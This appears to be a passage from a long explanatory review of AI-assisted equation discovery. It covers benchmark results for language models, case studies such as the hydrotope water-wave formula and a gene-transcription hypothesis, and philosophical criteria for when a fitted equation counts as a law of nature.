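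In the simulated worlds, recall helped the models find the published part of the law. They recovered at least that part for 92% of the 11 familiar problems and 61% of the 46 unfamiliar ones. They recovered the complete law, including its added terms, in only 12% to 13% of cases, whether or not the formula was familiar. For example, all fourteen models found the published Beer–Lambert law for the absorption of light, but none found the whole altered version. GPT-6 did far better than average, recovering the complete law on 39% of the unfamiliar problems, so its success can't come mainly from recalling the published formulas.

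### The same problem in both settings

The Keeling curve is the record of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958. On the real data, GPT-5.5 combined a cubic trend with three yearly cycles and scored 0.78, well above the published reference with 12 constants. In the simulated version, the hidden law was an exponential, A + B·exp(k(t − T₀)). GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential and a quadratic to its measurements, then submitted the quadratic:

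369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²

where x is the number of years since 2000 and the result is in parts per million (ppm). This has the right trend but the wrong form, and scored 0.25.

The two forms are very hard to tell apart between 1958 and 2026, the only years the simulator allows, because an exponential with a similar slope and curvature can stay within 1 ppm of this quadratic. By 2100, the two would differ by roughly 100 ppm or more. To choose between them, GPT-5.5 would have had to average away the noise or rely on the physical argument that emissions have tended to grow by a percentage each year.

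The same model had the opposite result with the refractive index of crystals. It found the complete hidden law, n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ², where n is the index and λ the wavelength. It began with the first two terms and added the last after comparing the errors of several forms. On the real crystals, it submitted a different kind of series and scored only 0.21.

These cases aren't exceptional. Average fit and structure score have a correlation of 0.83 across the fourteen models, but across GPT-6's individual problems the correlation is only 0.06. A good fit on one real dataset is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the model would find the true form in a simulated version of the same problem.

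### Submitting the wrong candidate

GPT-5.5 had the right form for the simulated Keeling curve among its candidates but submitted another. To see how common this is, Huang and colleagues scored the intermediate formulas from the 66 real-data problems without separate groups. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 0.14 higher for fit than its final answer. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04. Several weaker models had found formulas about as good as those of the leading models but didn't submit them.

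The gap somewhat overstates what a model could gain, because the team picked the best candidate using the test data, which no model could do, and some candidates will have scored well by luck. In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini made 20 separate attempts at every real-data problem, and the team also took validity into account. When the model chose among five of its own finished formulas, 60% of its choices were worse than another formula in the group on fit or validity and no better on the other, so a trade-off between the two can't explain those choices. Anyone using such a system on new data should therefore keep all the candidates and compare them on measurements not used in the search.

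## Has the approach found equations that scientists did not have?

In SciLaws-Bench, language models wrote some formulas that fit real measurements better than the published ones, but a better benchmark score doesn't show that a formula is useful to scientists. Stronger evidence comes from research projects in which people tested a new equation further or built on it. The clearest cases concern water waves, gene transcription, the inside of the proton, learning in humans and animals, and the performance of neural networks.

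### Proving a formula and testing one

The water-wave formulas came from exact calculations, while most of the others came from measurements, and this affects how far anyone can check them. For example, if we put n points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines cut the circle into at most 1 + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 pieces. Mathematicians can prove this formula for every n from the geometry alone. The maximums for one to five points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggest the simpler formula 2ⁿ⁻¹, but that formula gives 32 for six points, where the maximum is 31.

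More tests can support a formula fitted to measurements, but they cannot prove it. Physicists can derive Kepler's third law from Newton's law of gravitation, but Newton's law itself rests on measurements, and Mercury's orbit turned out to differ slightly from what the law predicts.

### A formula for water waves

When waves on deep water meet, they can exchange energy. The *amplitude* Aₙ measures how strongly n waves interact, and models of a wind-driven sea depend on these amplitudes. In 1997, the physicist Y. V. Lvov calculated the amplitude for five waves travelling along a single line by adding 81 contributions. The result was a table of simple expressions, each valid for a different range of frequencies, and no general formula was known.

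A computer can calculate the exact amplitude for any chosen frequencies with a method called Berends–Giele recursion, which builds up the answer from smaller groups of waves. It returns a number and not a formula. Arkani-Hamed, Calisto and colleagues (2026), in *Surface Water Wave Scattering and the Hydrotope*, describe how they found a one-term formula for the simplest range of frequencies, then gave it to Claude Opus 4.6 along with the equations of motion and the recursion. At first the model didn't get beyond the simplest range either. After further prompts about the other ranges, it found

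Aₙ = 2ⁿ⁻¹·ω₁ω₂·Σ_S (−1)^|S|·[β² − Σ_{i in S} ωᵢ²]₊ⁿ⁻³

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the frequencies of the two waves whose wavenumbers are negative, and β² is the smaller of ω₁² and ω₂². S runs over every subset of the other waves, |S| is the number of waves in the subset, and [ ]₊ replaces a negative value with zero.

Take five waves with frequencies −2.75, 5, 1, 2 and −5.25, so that β² = 7.5625. The subsets contribute as follows:

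| Subset of the other waves | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5625² | +57.19 |
| 1 | (7.5625 − 1)² | −43.07 |
| 2 | (7.5625 − 4)² | −12.69 |
| 1 and 2 | (7.5625 − 5)² | +6.57 |
| Any with −5.25 | 7.5625 − 27.5625 is negative | 0 |

The total is 8, so A₅ = 16 × (−2.75) × 5 × 8 = −1,760, which matches the recursion exactly. The one-term formula uses only the first row and gives about −12,580.

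Claude also recognised the sum as the volume of a slice through a box, a shape the team named the *hydrotope*. The formula reproduces all of Lvov's table. The work took less than two days, and Arkani-Hamed and colleagues think people would almost certainly have found such a simple formula eventually. The model's main contribution was therefore speed, though nobody could be sure beforehand that a simple formula existed.

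Two months later, *The Hydrotope in the Water-Wave Action*, by a separate team (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026), derived the formula from the equations of motion. The derivation splits the amplitude into parts that each multiply a pair of frequencies. Writing H for the sum over subsets, the pair ω₁ω₂ has the coefficient (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2)·H, each pair within the other group has the coefficient 2H, and the mixed pairs cancel. Conservation of energy and momentum makes the products within the other group add up to ω₁ω₂. In the example, 1×2 − 1×5.25 − 2×5.25 = −13.75, which equals −2.75 × 5. Adding the parts gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ω₁ω₂H, the formula that Claude had found.

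Cao and colleagues also found the same geometry in the individual interaction terms, before they are summed, so the formula has already led to further work. Their proof applies to ideal water, which has infinite depth and no viscosity. Only measurements can show how closely a real sea follows these equations.

### Rediscovery, and a new formula for six waves

Zhou, a member of the original team, then co-wrote *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026), which studies how reliably AI agents could find the formula. The experiments took place before the formula was public, so the models could not have memorised it. Six agents each attempted the problem once with a true hint, once with a false hint and once with no hint. The true hint was that a different polynomial applies in each frequency range. Four of the six agents found the complete formula with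 the true hint, and none found it with the false hint or with no hint.

Fifteen of the 18 runs found a correct formula for at least one range, but most failed to combine the ranges or tested the result too narrowly. For example, Codex 5.5 left out the rule that replaces negative values with zero. This causes an error when β² = 16 and two other waves each have a squared frequency of 9, because 16 − 18 is negative and should be replaced with zero, but its square is positive. None of the agent's 20 tests included such a case.

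PySR, Operon, DSR, LaSR and LLM-SR also failed, although they had 750 computed amplitudes for five waves and the agents had used only about 100. The agents could choose each new calculation to test a particular idea. However, LLM-SR generated only 100 candidates per run, far fewer than in its original tests, and Zhou and colleagues did not let the regression programs request new data.

They then set up teams in which two agents worked on the problem while a third assigned tasks and checked the results with its own code. Two such teams found the complete formula without a hint. These teams also used more computing than the single agents, so the division of labour may not be why they succeeded.

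A third team worked on an unsolved case, six waves with three negative wavenumbers. People chose the problem, supplied the recursion code and the known formulas, and suggested two properties to test. After about 14 hours and $353 worth of computing, the agents had found

A₆ = 32i·N / (ω₁ω₂ω₃ + ω₄ω₅ω₆)

in units where gravity is 1. N is a sum of polynomials, some of which apply only in certain ranges. An earlier version failed a test in the fifth round, and the errors showed that it lacked corrections for pairs of boundaries between ranges.

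The checking agent compared the final formula with the recursion at 140 points spread over 58 ranges, and every value matched exactly. The researchers later tested one point in each of 328 ranges and 200 more random points, and these also matched exactly. All these checks used the same recursion code, so they could not reveal an error in it. The researchers report that people have since verified the formula, but they do not say how.

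The six-wave formula is new but not simple, since one of its polynomials is more than 20 lines long. No formula is known for seven or more waves. A similar result in particle physics has progressed further. GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for interactions among gluons, the particles that bind quarks. Another model then proved it, and researchers verified the proof.

### A hypothesis about gene transcription

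Saveliev and colleagues used IGSR to study RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies human genes into RNA. The enzyme often pauses while copying, and their data recorded where it paused, along with up to 263 features such as the nearby DNA letters. Scientists had no accepted formula for this pausing. IGSR's equation had a mean squared error of 0.0111, slightly better than the 0.0119 of the next-best readable equation. A neural network had a lower error, 0.0072, but it gives no readable equation.

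In a second study, the researchers predicted how strong each pause was and added data on *methylation*, a chemical mark on DNA. Methylation had an overall negative weight in the resulting equation, which suggested that methylation within a gene reduces pausing. Biologists already knew that methylation near the start of a gene can prevent copying from beginning, but its effect further along was disputed.

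The team tested the idea on human colon cancer cells by removing methylation with the drug 5-azacytidine. The enzyme then paused more often and more strongly, as predicted, in both biological replicates. The team reported p-values below 10⁻³², but calculated them by treating thousands of pause sites as separate observations, and had only two replicates. The drug also enters RNA and is toxic to cells, so lost methylation may not be the only cause. A test by another laboratory, using a different way to remove methylation, would be more convincing.

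The experiment tested only the direction of one effect, not the whole equation, which Saveliev and colleagues call an "interpretable approximation". It is also unclear how much the LLM contributed. People added the methylation data and designed the experiment, and an ordinary linear regression might also have given methylation a negative weight. IGSR found the effect in 7 of 10 runs on the original data and 6 of 10 on an independent replicate.

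### Compact formulas for the proton

A *parton distribution* describes the chance of finding a particular kind of quark or gluon that carries a fraction x of a proton's momentum. It also depends on the collision's energy scale, Q. Physicists need these distributions to predict results at the Large Hadron Collider, but don't know their exact mathematical form.

Song, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression*, present IdeaSearchFitter, in which LLMs write a short physical rationale before proposing each formula. Its data were 400 values for each kind of particle, taken from CT18, an existing fit to experimental results. For the antiparticle of the up quark, it found

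x·f(x, Q) = p₁·log(1 + p₂·log Q)·log(1/x)·(1 − x)^(p₄ + p₅·log Q)

The formula has only four constants. The factor log(1/x) makes low-momentum antiquarks common, and the last factor makes them vanish as x approaches 1.

The search used values of Q from 2 to 5 GeV, and the test used 100 GeV. The error measure was the reduced χ², which is roughly the average squared error in units of the uncertainty, so a good fit scores about 1. The new formula scored 37 and PySR's scored 129, meaning their typical errors were about 6 and 11 times the uncertainty. Song and colleagues chose both formulas by their scores at 100 GeV, so neither score is a fully independent test. The prompts also mentioned the known equations for how the distributions change with Q, information that PySR did not have.

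Those equations already give the values at 100 GeV more accurately than the new formula does, but the formula is short and easy to calculate. To improve on CT18, a formula would have to fit the original collision data better.

The same system produced a readable description of how a supernova's brightness changes, exp(−0.0088t²) before the peak and exp(−0.043t) after it. PySR's formula fit about equally well but did not separate the two phases. Operon's formula was much longer and had less than half the error.

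### Models of learning in humans and animals

Psychologists often describe learning from rewards with a short program. In a standard one, an option's value V changes after a reward r according to

V ← V + α·(r − V)

With α = 0.2, a reward of 1 raises an option's value from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes the person or animal more likely to choose that option again.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to find programs that model recorded choices from three species. An LLM repeatedly rewrote the programs, and the search favoured those that made the recorded choices most probable. For each species, it found programs that outperformed the best existing models.

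Other researchers have since built on the method. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that human modellers normally do. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes another automated system and reports new insights into how learning works.

Different learning programs, like different equations, can make the same predictions, which *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes as a key challenge for automated searches. Suppose choices depend only on the difference in value between a left and a right option. After a reward on the left, one program adds 0.1 to the left option's value, and another subtracts 0.1 from the right option's. Both change the difference by the same amount, so they predict identical choices, and recording more choices cannot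 distinguish them. Brain recordings might, if they showed which value had changed.

### Scaling laws for neural networks

A *scaling law* predicts how well a neural network will perform from smaller experiments. The best-known one, called Chinchilla, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the network's prediction error, N its number of adjustable weights and D the amount of training data. The other symbols are fitted constants. SLDAgent, a system in which LLM agents search for new laws and ways to fit them, made better predictions than human-written laws on its test problems, as Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SLDBench v2*, recount.

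However, the older Chinchilla formula is not hard to improve on. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that it often fits poorly and has no theoretical basis. In the formula, the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on the size of the network. *Skaling* (2026) adds one exponent that lets data and network size interact, which reduces errors outside the fitted range by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

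Meng and colleagues tested eight current agents on 30 harder problems, where the law had to predict experiments larger than any in the data. When the agents received all the smaller experiments, their median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.455 for a standard power law. But the team had selected problems on which that power law did poorly, so the gap is larger than it would be on scaling problems in general.

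In a second version, the agents had to choose which experiments to pay for. Their median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and at least a fifth of each agent's runs either gave no usable answer or predicted worse than using the average value every time. Many agents bought mostly cheap experiments, which often can't show how a law behaves at a larger scale. The agents also wrote a separate law for each problem, so good scores here don't mean they found a single new law that could replace Chinchilla.

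### What the new equations changed

The hydrotope is the strongest of these results. It replaced a table of special cases with one formula, which a separate team proved, learning more about water waves in the process. It changed what physicists know about the consequences of accepted equations, but not the equations themselves. The six-wave result adds to that knowledge but has not yet simplified it.

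Of the results based on measurements, the methylation hypothesis comes closest to changing what scientists believe about nature, mainly because a laboratory experiment followed it. The parton formula is a simpler description of values that physicists already had. The learning programs and scaling laws are better fits to data, though the learning programs may become more than that if experiments confirm the mechanisms they suggest.

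These cases can't show how often the approach works, because researchers rarely publish searches that found nothing useful, and usually publish nothing if they abandon the whole project. Zhou and colleagues, unusually, released the records of all 18 runs, including the 14 that missed the complete formula. Song and colleagues also report that IdeaSearchFitter did poorly on two of eight real datasets.

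## When does a fitted equation count as a discovered law?

An equation can be short, fit its data and make correct predictions without being a law of nature. The best-known example is the Titius–Bode rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, which Johann Titius published in 1766 and Johann Bode made famous. With Earth's distance as the unit, the rule is

a = 0.4 + 0.3·2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Mars and so on.

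| Object | n | Rule | True distance | Year of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.39 | ancient |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | ancient |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | ancient |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | ancient |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 | ancient |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

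The Titius–Bode rule, a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, gives the planets' distances from the Sun in astronomical units (AU). Uranus was discovered within about 2% of the rule's next value, and Ceres was found near 2.8 AU, where the rule had predicted a planet but none was known. The rule's value for Neptune, however, was 29% too large. Mercury had needed an exception from the start, since n = −1 would put it at 0.55 AU.

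Johann Balmer's formula of 1885 also came from matching a few numbers. Hot hydrogen gives off light at certain wavelengths, or *lines*, and Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, found that the four visible ones fit

λ = B·m²/(m² − 4)

with B = 364.56 nanometres and m = 3, 4, 5 and 6. The results are 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1 nanometres, all very close to the measurements. For m = 7 the formula gives 397.0, and a colleague told Balmer that astronomers had already seen that line. In 1888 Johannes Rydberg published a more general form,

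1/λ = R·(1/k² − 1/m²)

where k = 2 gives Balmer's lines. Physicists later found the lines for k = 1 in the ultraviolet and for k = 3 in the infrared. Nobody knew why the formula worked until 1913, when Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom and calculated R from the electron's mass and charge and other known constants. Quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's model in the 1920s, but the formula survived.

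### Six possible requirements

An equation has to be new to count as a discovery, but not to count as a law. Kepler's third law is still a law when a program rediscovers it. King calls Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes, the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. The earlier program BACON had only recovered known laws. If novelty is required, no equation that a program recovers on a benchmark counts as a discovery, even an altered version of a known law, because the benchmark's designers already know the answer.

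Prediction outside the fitted range is the most widely accepted requirement. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) insist that physics needs explicit theories that observations could refute. The Titius–Bode rule would have met the prediction requirement in 1801, though Neptune's distance later refuted it. Suppose a planet beyond Saturn was equally likely to lie anywhere from 1.2 to 3 times Saturn's distance from the Sun, on a logarithmic scale. The chance of it falling as close as Uranus did to the rule's prediction of 19.6 astronomical units would be about 1 in 20. Such a close match is good evidence for a single rule fixed in advance, but a program that tries millions of formulas will find many that match this well by luck.

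Guimerà and Sales-Pardo defend simplicity as a requirement for laws, as does the philosopher David Lewis. This requirement would exclude most of PTB-Search's six-term sums, however well they predict. Balmer's formula, which covers a whole series of spectral lines with one fitted constant, meets it better than the Titius–Bode rule, which used three constants and an exception to cover six planets. However, simplicity alone would not have been enough to reject the Titius–Bode rule.

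Another philosopher, James Woodward, emphasises stability under intervention, meaning that a relation should still hold when someone changes one of its quantities. If Earth were moved to 1.2 times its current distance from the Sun, it would break the Titius–Bode rule but still obey Kepler's third law, with a year 1.31 times as long. Space agencies have in effect done this experiment by putting probes into orbit around the Sun at distances they chose.

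Lou and colleagues want discovered equations to be consistent with established physics. This requirement would exclude the asymmetric stress in one of the Scientific Generative Agent's material laws. Applied without exception, it would also have excluded Bohr's model, in which an electron circles the nucleus without losing energy, contrary to the accepted theory of electromagnetism. Conflict with a well-tested theory is therefore strong evidence against an equation, but doesn't automatically rule it out.

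The strictest requirement is a mechanism, meaning the entities and processes that produce the regularity. This would exclude Balmer's formula before Bohr explained it in 1913, and Newton's law of gravitation as Newton left it, since he declined to guess at the cause of gravity. A mechanism therefore seems too much to require of a law, although it is reasonable to require one of an explanation.

### Lewis: laws as the best summary

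In *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis describes many ways to organise the truths about the world into systems of axioms and their consequences. A complete list of facts would be *strong*, meaning very informative, but not at all simple, while a system with one trivial axiom would be simple but weak. For Lewis, a law is a generalisation that appears, as an axiom or a consequence, in every true system with a best combination of simplicity and strength.

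The description length used in equation discovery balances simplicity against fit for one dataset at a time. Lewis similarly balances simplicity against strength, but across the whole of science, so an equation can become a law by following from other laws. Kepler's third law follows very nearly from Newton's laws, so it adds nothing to the length of a system that already contains them. The Titius–Bode rule would need its own axiom, which would have supplied only a few distances in one planetary system even if Neptune had fitted.

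On this account, whether a machine-found equation is a law depends on what it adds to everything else we know, so a benchmark score can't show that it is one. The formula for the water-wave amplitude does well by this standard because it follows from the accepted equations of motion. LLM-PySR's formula for battery life would probably not count as a law, because it covers only one collection of batteries.

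Lewis's account has two difficulties when applied to fitted equations. First, its systems contain only truths, while nearly every fitted equation is approximate. Even Kepler's third law is slightly wrong for real planets, because they pull on one another. A usable version of the account therefore has to trade accuracy against simplicity and strength as well. Second, simplicity depends on the vocabulary, since anyone can shorten a theory by inventing a symbol for the whole of it. Lewis answered in a 1983 paper that the basic terms must refer to natural properties. Equation-discovery programs have the same problem on a small scale, because the permitted operations determine which formulas are short.

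### Woodward: relations that hold under intervention

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward bases his account of explanation on this difference. An *intervention* on X changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X. A generalisation is *invariant* if it still holds under at least some interventions. It need not be universal. A spring's force is proportional to its stretch only up to a limit, but within that limit the relation can still explain the force.

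Interventions also give an equation a direction, from cause to effect. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) uses the standard example of a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate either length from the other. But lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, while lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground doesn't change the pole. Symbolic accuracy ignores this direction, so a program gets full credit on LSR-Transform for solving an energy formula for the mass, whether or not changing the energy would change the mass.

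For a machine-found equation, Woodward's account puts the emphasis on how people collected the data. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) give a clean example. An object moves in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, and two candidate laws for its inward acceleration are

1/r²  and  r

Suppose one law gives an inward acceleration of 1/r² and another gives r. Both give 1 at radius 1, so they predict the same motion for an object in a circular orbit at that radius, and even an endless, noise-free recording of the orbit can't distinguish them. If the object is instead released from rest at radius 2, the initial accelerations are 0.25 and 2, and after 0.4 time units the predicted radii differ by 0.138. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, choosing the law whose prediction is closer to the measured radius would be wrong about 25% of the time after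 one release, but only about 1.5% of the time after averaging ten.

Yuan and Liu prove that, under fairly general conditions, a learner can recover the law to any accuracy only if, for every pair of different candidates, some permitted experiment can tell them apart. They also calculate how much data the learner needs if it assumes no formula, only that the law doesn't change too sharply. For a law with two inputs, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much data in the worst case if the learner observes only the motion, and 100 times as much if it can measure the rates of change directly. If the skeleton is known and has a few constants to fit, the same improvement usually takes about ten times as much data. Choosing the right skeleton therefore greatly reduces the data needed.

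Changing the conditions can also expose bad reasoning behind a result that looks correct. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), coding agents tried to rediscover a known quantity used to identify particles in a simulated detector. In 8 of 28 attempts, the result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when the conditions changed.

Woodward allows interventions that are impossible in practice, as long as there is a good basis for saying what would happen. This answers the objection that nobody can intervene on the expansion of the universe. Newton's laws provide that basis for Earth at a distance of 1.2. In a field without an established theory, only real experiments, or natural events that resemble them, can provide it.

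### Equations that describe and equations that explain

A *phenomenological* equation relates observed quantities, while a *mechanistic* one represents the parts and processes that produce them. Balmer's formula is phenomenological, and nothing in it suggests that its constant B depends on the nucleus. Bohr's model is mechanistic and includes the nucleus. With the nucleus's mass taken into account, it predicts that the red line of a heavier form of hydrogen would have a wavelength 0.18 nanometres shorter than ordinary hydrogen's. In 1931 Harold Urey and his colleagues used shifts of this kind to discover that heavier form, deuterium.

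The same equation can be phenomenological or mechanistic, depending on what stands behind it. The speed of many reactions in living cells follows the Michaelis–Menten formula,

v = V·S/(K + S)

where S is the concentration of the starting substance. A program could find this curve from measurements of S and v. The usual mechanism is that an enzyme binds a molecule of the substance, converts it and releases it, so the reaction levels off when nearly all the enzyme is busy. This tells a biochemist more than the curve does. Doubling the amount of enzyme should double V and leave K alone. A drug that competes for the same binding site should raise K and leave V alone. With V = 10, K = 2 and S = 2, the speed is 5. Doubling the enzyme raises it to 10, while enough of the drug to double K lowers it to 3.3. The same saturating curve also describes gases sticking to surfaces and predators catching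 prey, so the curve by itself can't identify the mechanism.

Posner and colleagues argue that science outside physics depends more on mechanisms than on laws. Biology has few relations that hold everywhere, but it has many parts and processes that recur in different combinations. They define a mechanism as a set of entities and the activities that change them, and treat a law as a mechanism with exceptionally broad scope. This view suits biology, where the useful result is often knowing what a drug or mutation will do. It fits physics less well, because Newton's law of gravitation has very broad scope but doesn't describe any process that carries the force.

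McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models*, argues that when data consist of many indirect measurements, incompatible mechanisms typically produce almost the same observed relationships. Good predictions and a coherent explanation are then not enough to establish which mechanism is correct. This problem applies especially to language models, which can write a plausible explanation for almost any equation.

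### Can current agents find the mechanism?

MechBench, from the Tsinghua group behind SRHarness, tests laws and mechanisms separately. According to 机器之心, the group took 16 kinds of real mechanism from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science and altered them in scientifically meaningful ways, so that agents could not solve the problems by reciting a textbook. This produced 512 problems, including a core set of 80. An agent receives observations and some scientific background, then submits a law for the observations and a mechanism behind that law.

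The group scores a mechanism by whether it gives the right values for internal quantities that the law alone doesn't determine. In the planetary example, the observed law relates period to distance, and the internal quantity is the planet's acceleration towards the Sun. The group also looked for rival mechanisms that would produce the same observations and removed the ambiguous problems. The results below are for the core set.

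| Model | Right law | Right mechanism | Mechanism wrong when the law was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.00% | 13.75% | 64.29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.50% | 47.50% | 43.10% |

GPT-5.6 Sol found the law in 28 problems and the mechanism in 11, while GPT-6 Astra found the law in 58 and the mechanism in 38. On problems with five alterations, though, GPT-6 Astra found the law in half and the complete mechanism in only 12.5%.

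Given the correct law, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent found 45% of the mechanisms in the core set. Much of its original failure therefore came from not having the law, but even with it, the agent missed more than half the mechanisms. This test is possible only because MechBench's designers know the hidden mechanisms. With real data, scientists would have to measure the internal quantities themselves.

Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, follow Woodward more directly. They took mechanisms from papers in 14 fields, turned them into simulations and ran the simulations on conditions recorded in unrelated real datasets. Agents had to explain the simulated results in words. A separate language model then read only the explanation and predicted whether the result would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed.

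The best agent, again using GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote explanations that let the reader predict correctly in 65% of these comparisons on easy tasks and 51% on hard ones. A verbal description of the true mechanism scored 88% and 83%, so some of the shortfall comes from the reader. Descriptions of mismatched mechanisms scored 38% and 40%. Agents using three other models scored below 40% on the hard tasks, partly because missing or invalid answers counted as empty explanations. Giving two of the agents summaries of patterns in the data raised their scores by 10 points, which suggests that they had overlooked useful evidence.

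A successful intervention doesn't prove that an agent has found the mechanism. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents restored a simulated system's behaviour without identifying what had gone wrong. They could interpret separate pieces of evidence and revise their ideas, but they couldn't work out what each possible cause would predict. Once they were given those predictions, they could pick out the decisive observation from a full record.

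A correct mechanism should also help with new problems. In *Unsatz* (2026), agents investigated a simulated world and then a related one. Agents that started the second investigation with a correct program for the first world solved the related world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without a correct program. Both groups almost always failed on a control world, so the benefit seems specific to the mechanism. Even agents with a correct program usually failed on the related world, however.

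### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' orbits, and Newton explained them with a force that also applies to falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999.

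The team then gave the network a little further training, this time to predict the force on each planet. A network that had already organised its knowledge around Newton's mechanics should learn this quickly, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance. But its force predictions were poor. When PySR searched for a formula that matched them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

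F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of shortcuts. They found something similar with the board game Othello, where networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still identified exactly the right set of legal moves. Training to predict the next move taught the networks only as much about the board as they needed for that task.

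The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction is weak evidence that a network has learned the law, but it doesn't show that such networks can't learn it. The force task may have been partly impossible, because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, while its orbit hardly depends on that mass. The positions may therefore not have contained the information the network needed. Asking for the acceleration would have been a fairer test.

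In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the network's design. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It never learned this accurately, so it couldn't compute a force that depends on distance. The team switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. The improved network predicted well, but by fitting an ellipse to the whole past orbit, as Kepler might have.

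It began to represent forces only when the team limited it to the most recent positions. In Newton's mechanics, these are enough:

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + (time step)²·acceleration

The network had too few points to fit an ellipse, so it had to use something like the acceleration. But the researchers chose this limit because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. The result shows that a modest hint can lead a network to a force law, but not that the network would have found the hint itself. King describes a related problem, open since the early discovery programs, of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers didn't supply.

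### The case for accepting useful fits

Scientists have often found an equation before they could explain it. In October 1900, Max Planck presented a formula for the radiation of hot bodies that matched new measurements. He derived it only in December, by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts. If scientists had ignored Planck's formula, or Balmer's formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen, until someone explained it, they would have lost two of the main clues that led to quantum mechanics.

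A correct equation can also come with a wrong mechanism. Shalyt and colleagues point out that James Clerk Maxwell first reached his theory of electromagnetism using imaginary vortices, which physicists later discarded while keeping the equations. Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham described the bending of light quite accurately, although they were mistaken about how vision works. Requiring a mechanism could therefore lead researchers to trust the less reliable part of a discovery.

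Language models can legitimately use prior knowledge to discover a law, as long as they don't just recite a known answer. Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations and Copernicus's arrangement of the planets, and Newton used Kepler's laws.

This history is a good reason to publish and test equations that nobody can yet explain, but a poor reason to believe any particular one, because we remember the fits that led somewhere. In 1596, more than 20 years before his third law, Kepler published another pattern. He fitted the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, between the spheres of the six known planets, and believed that this explained both the number of planets and their distances. The distances matched only roughly, and astronomers later discovered more planets.
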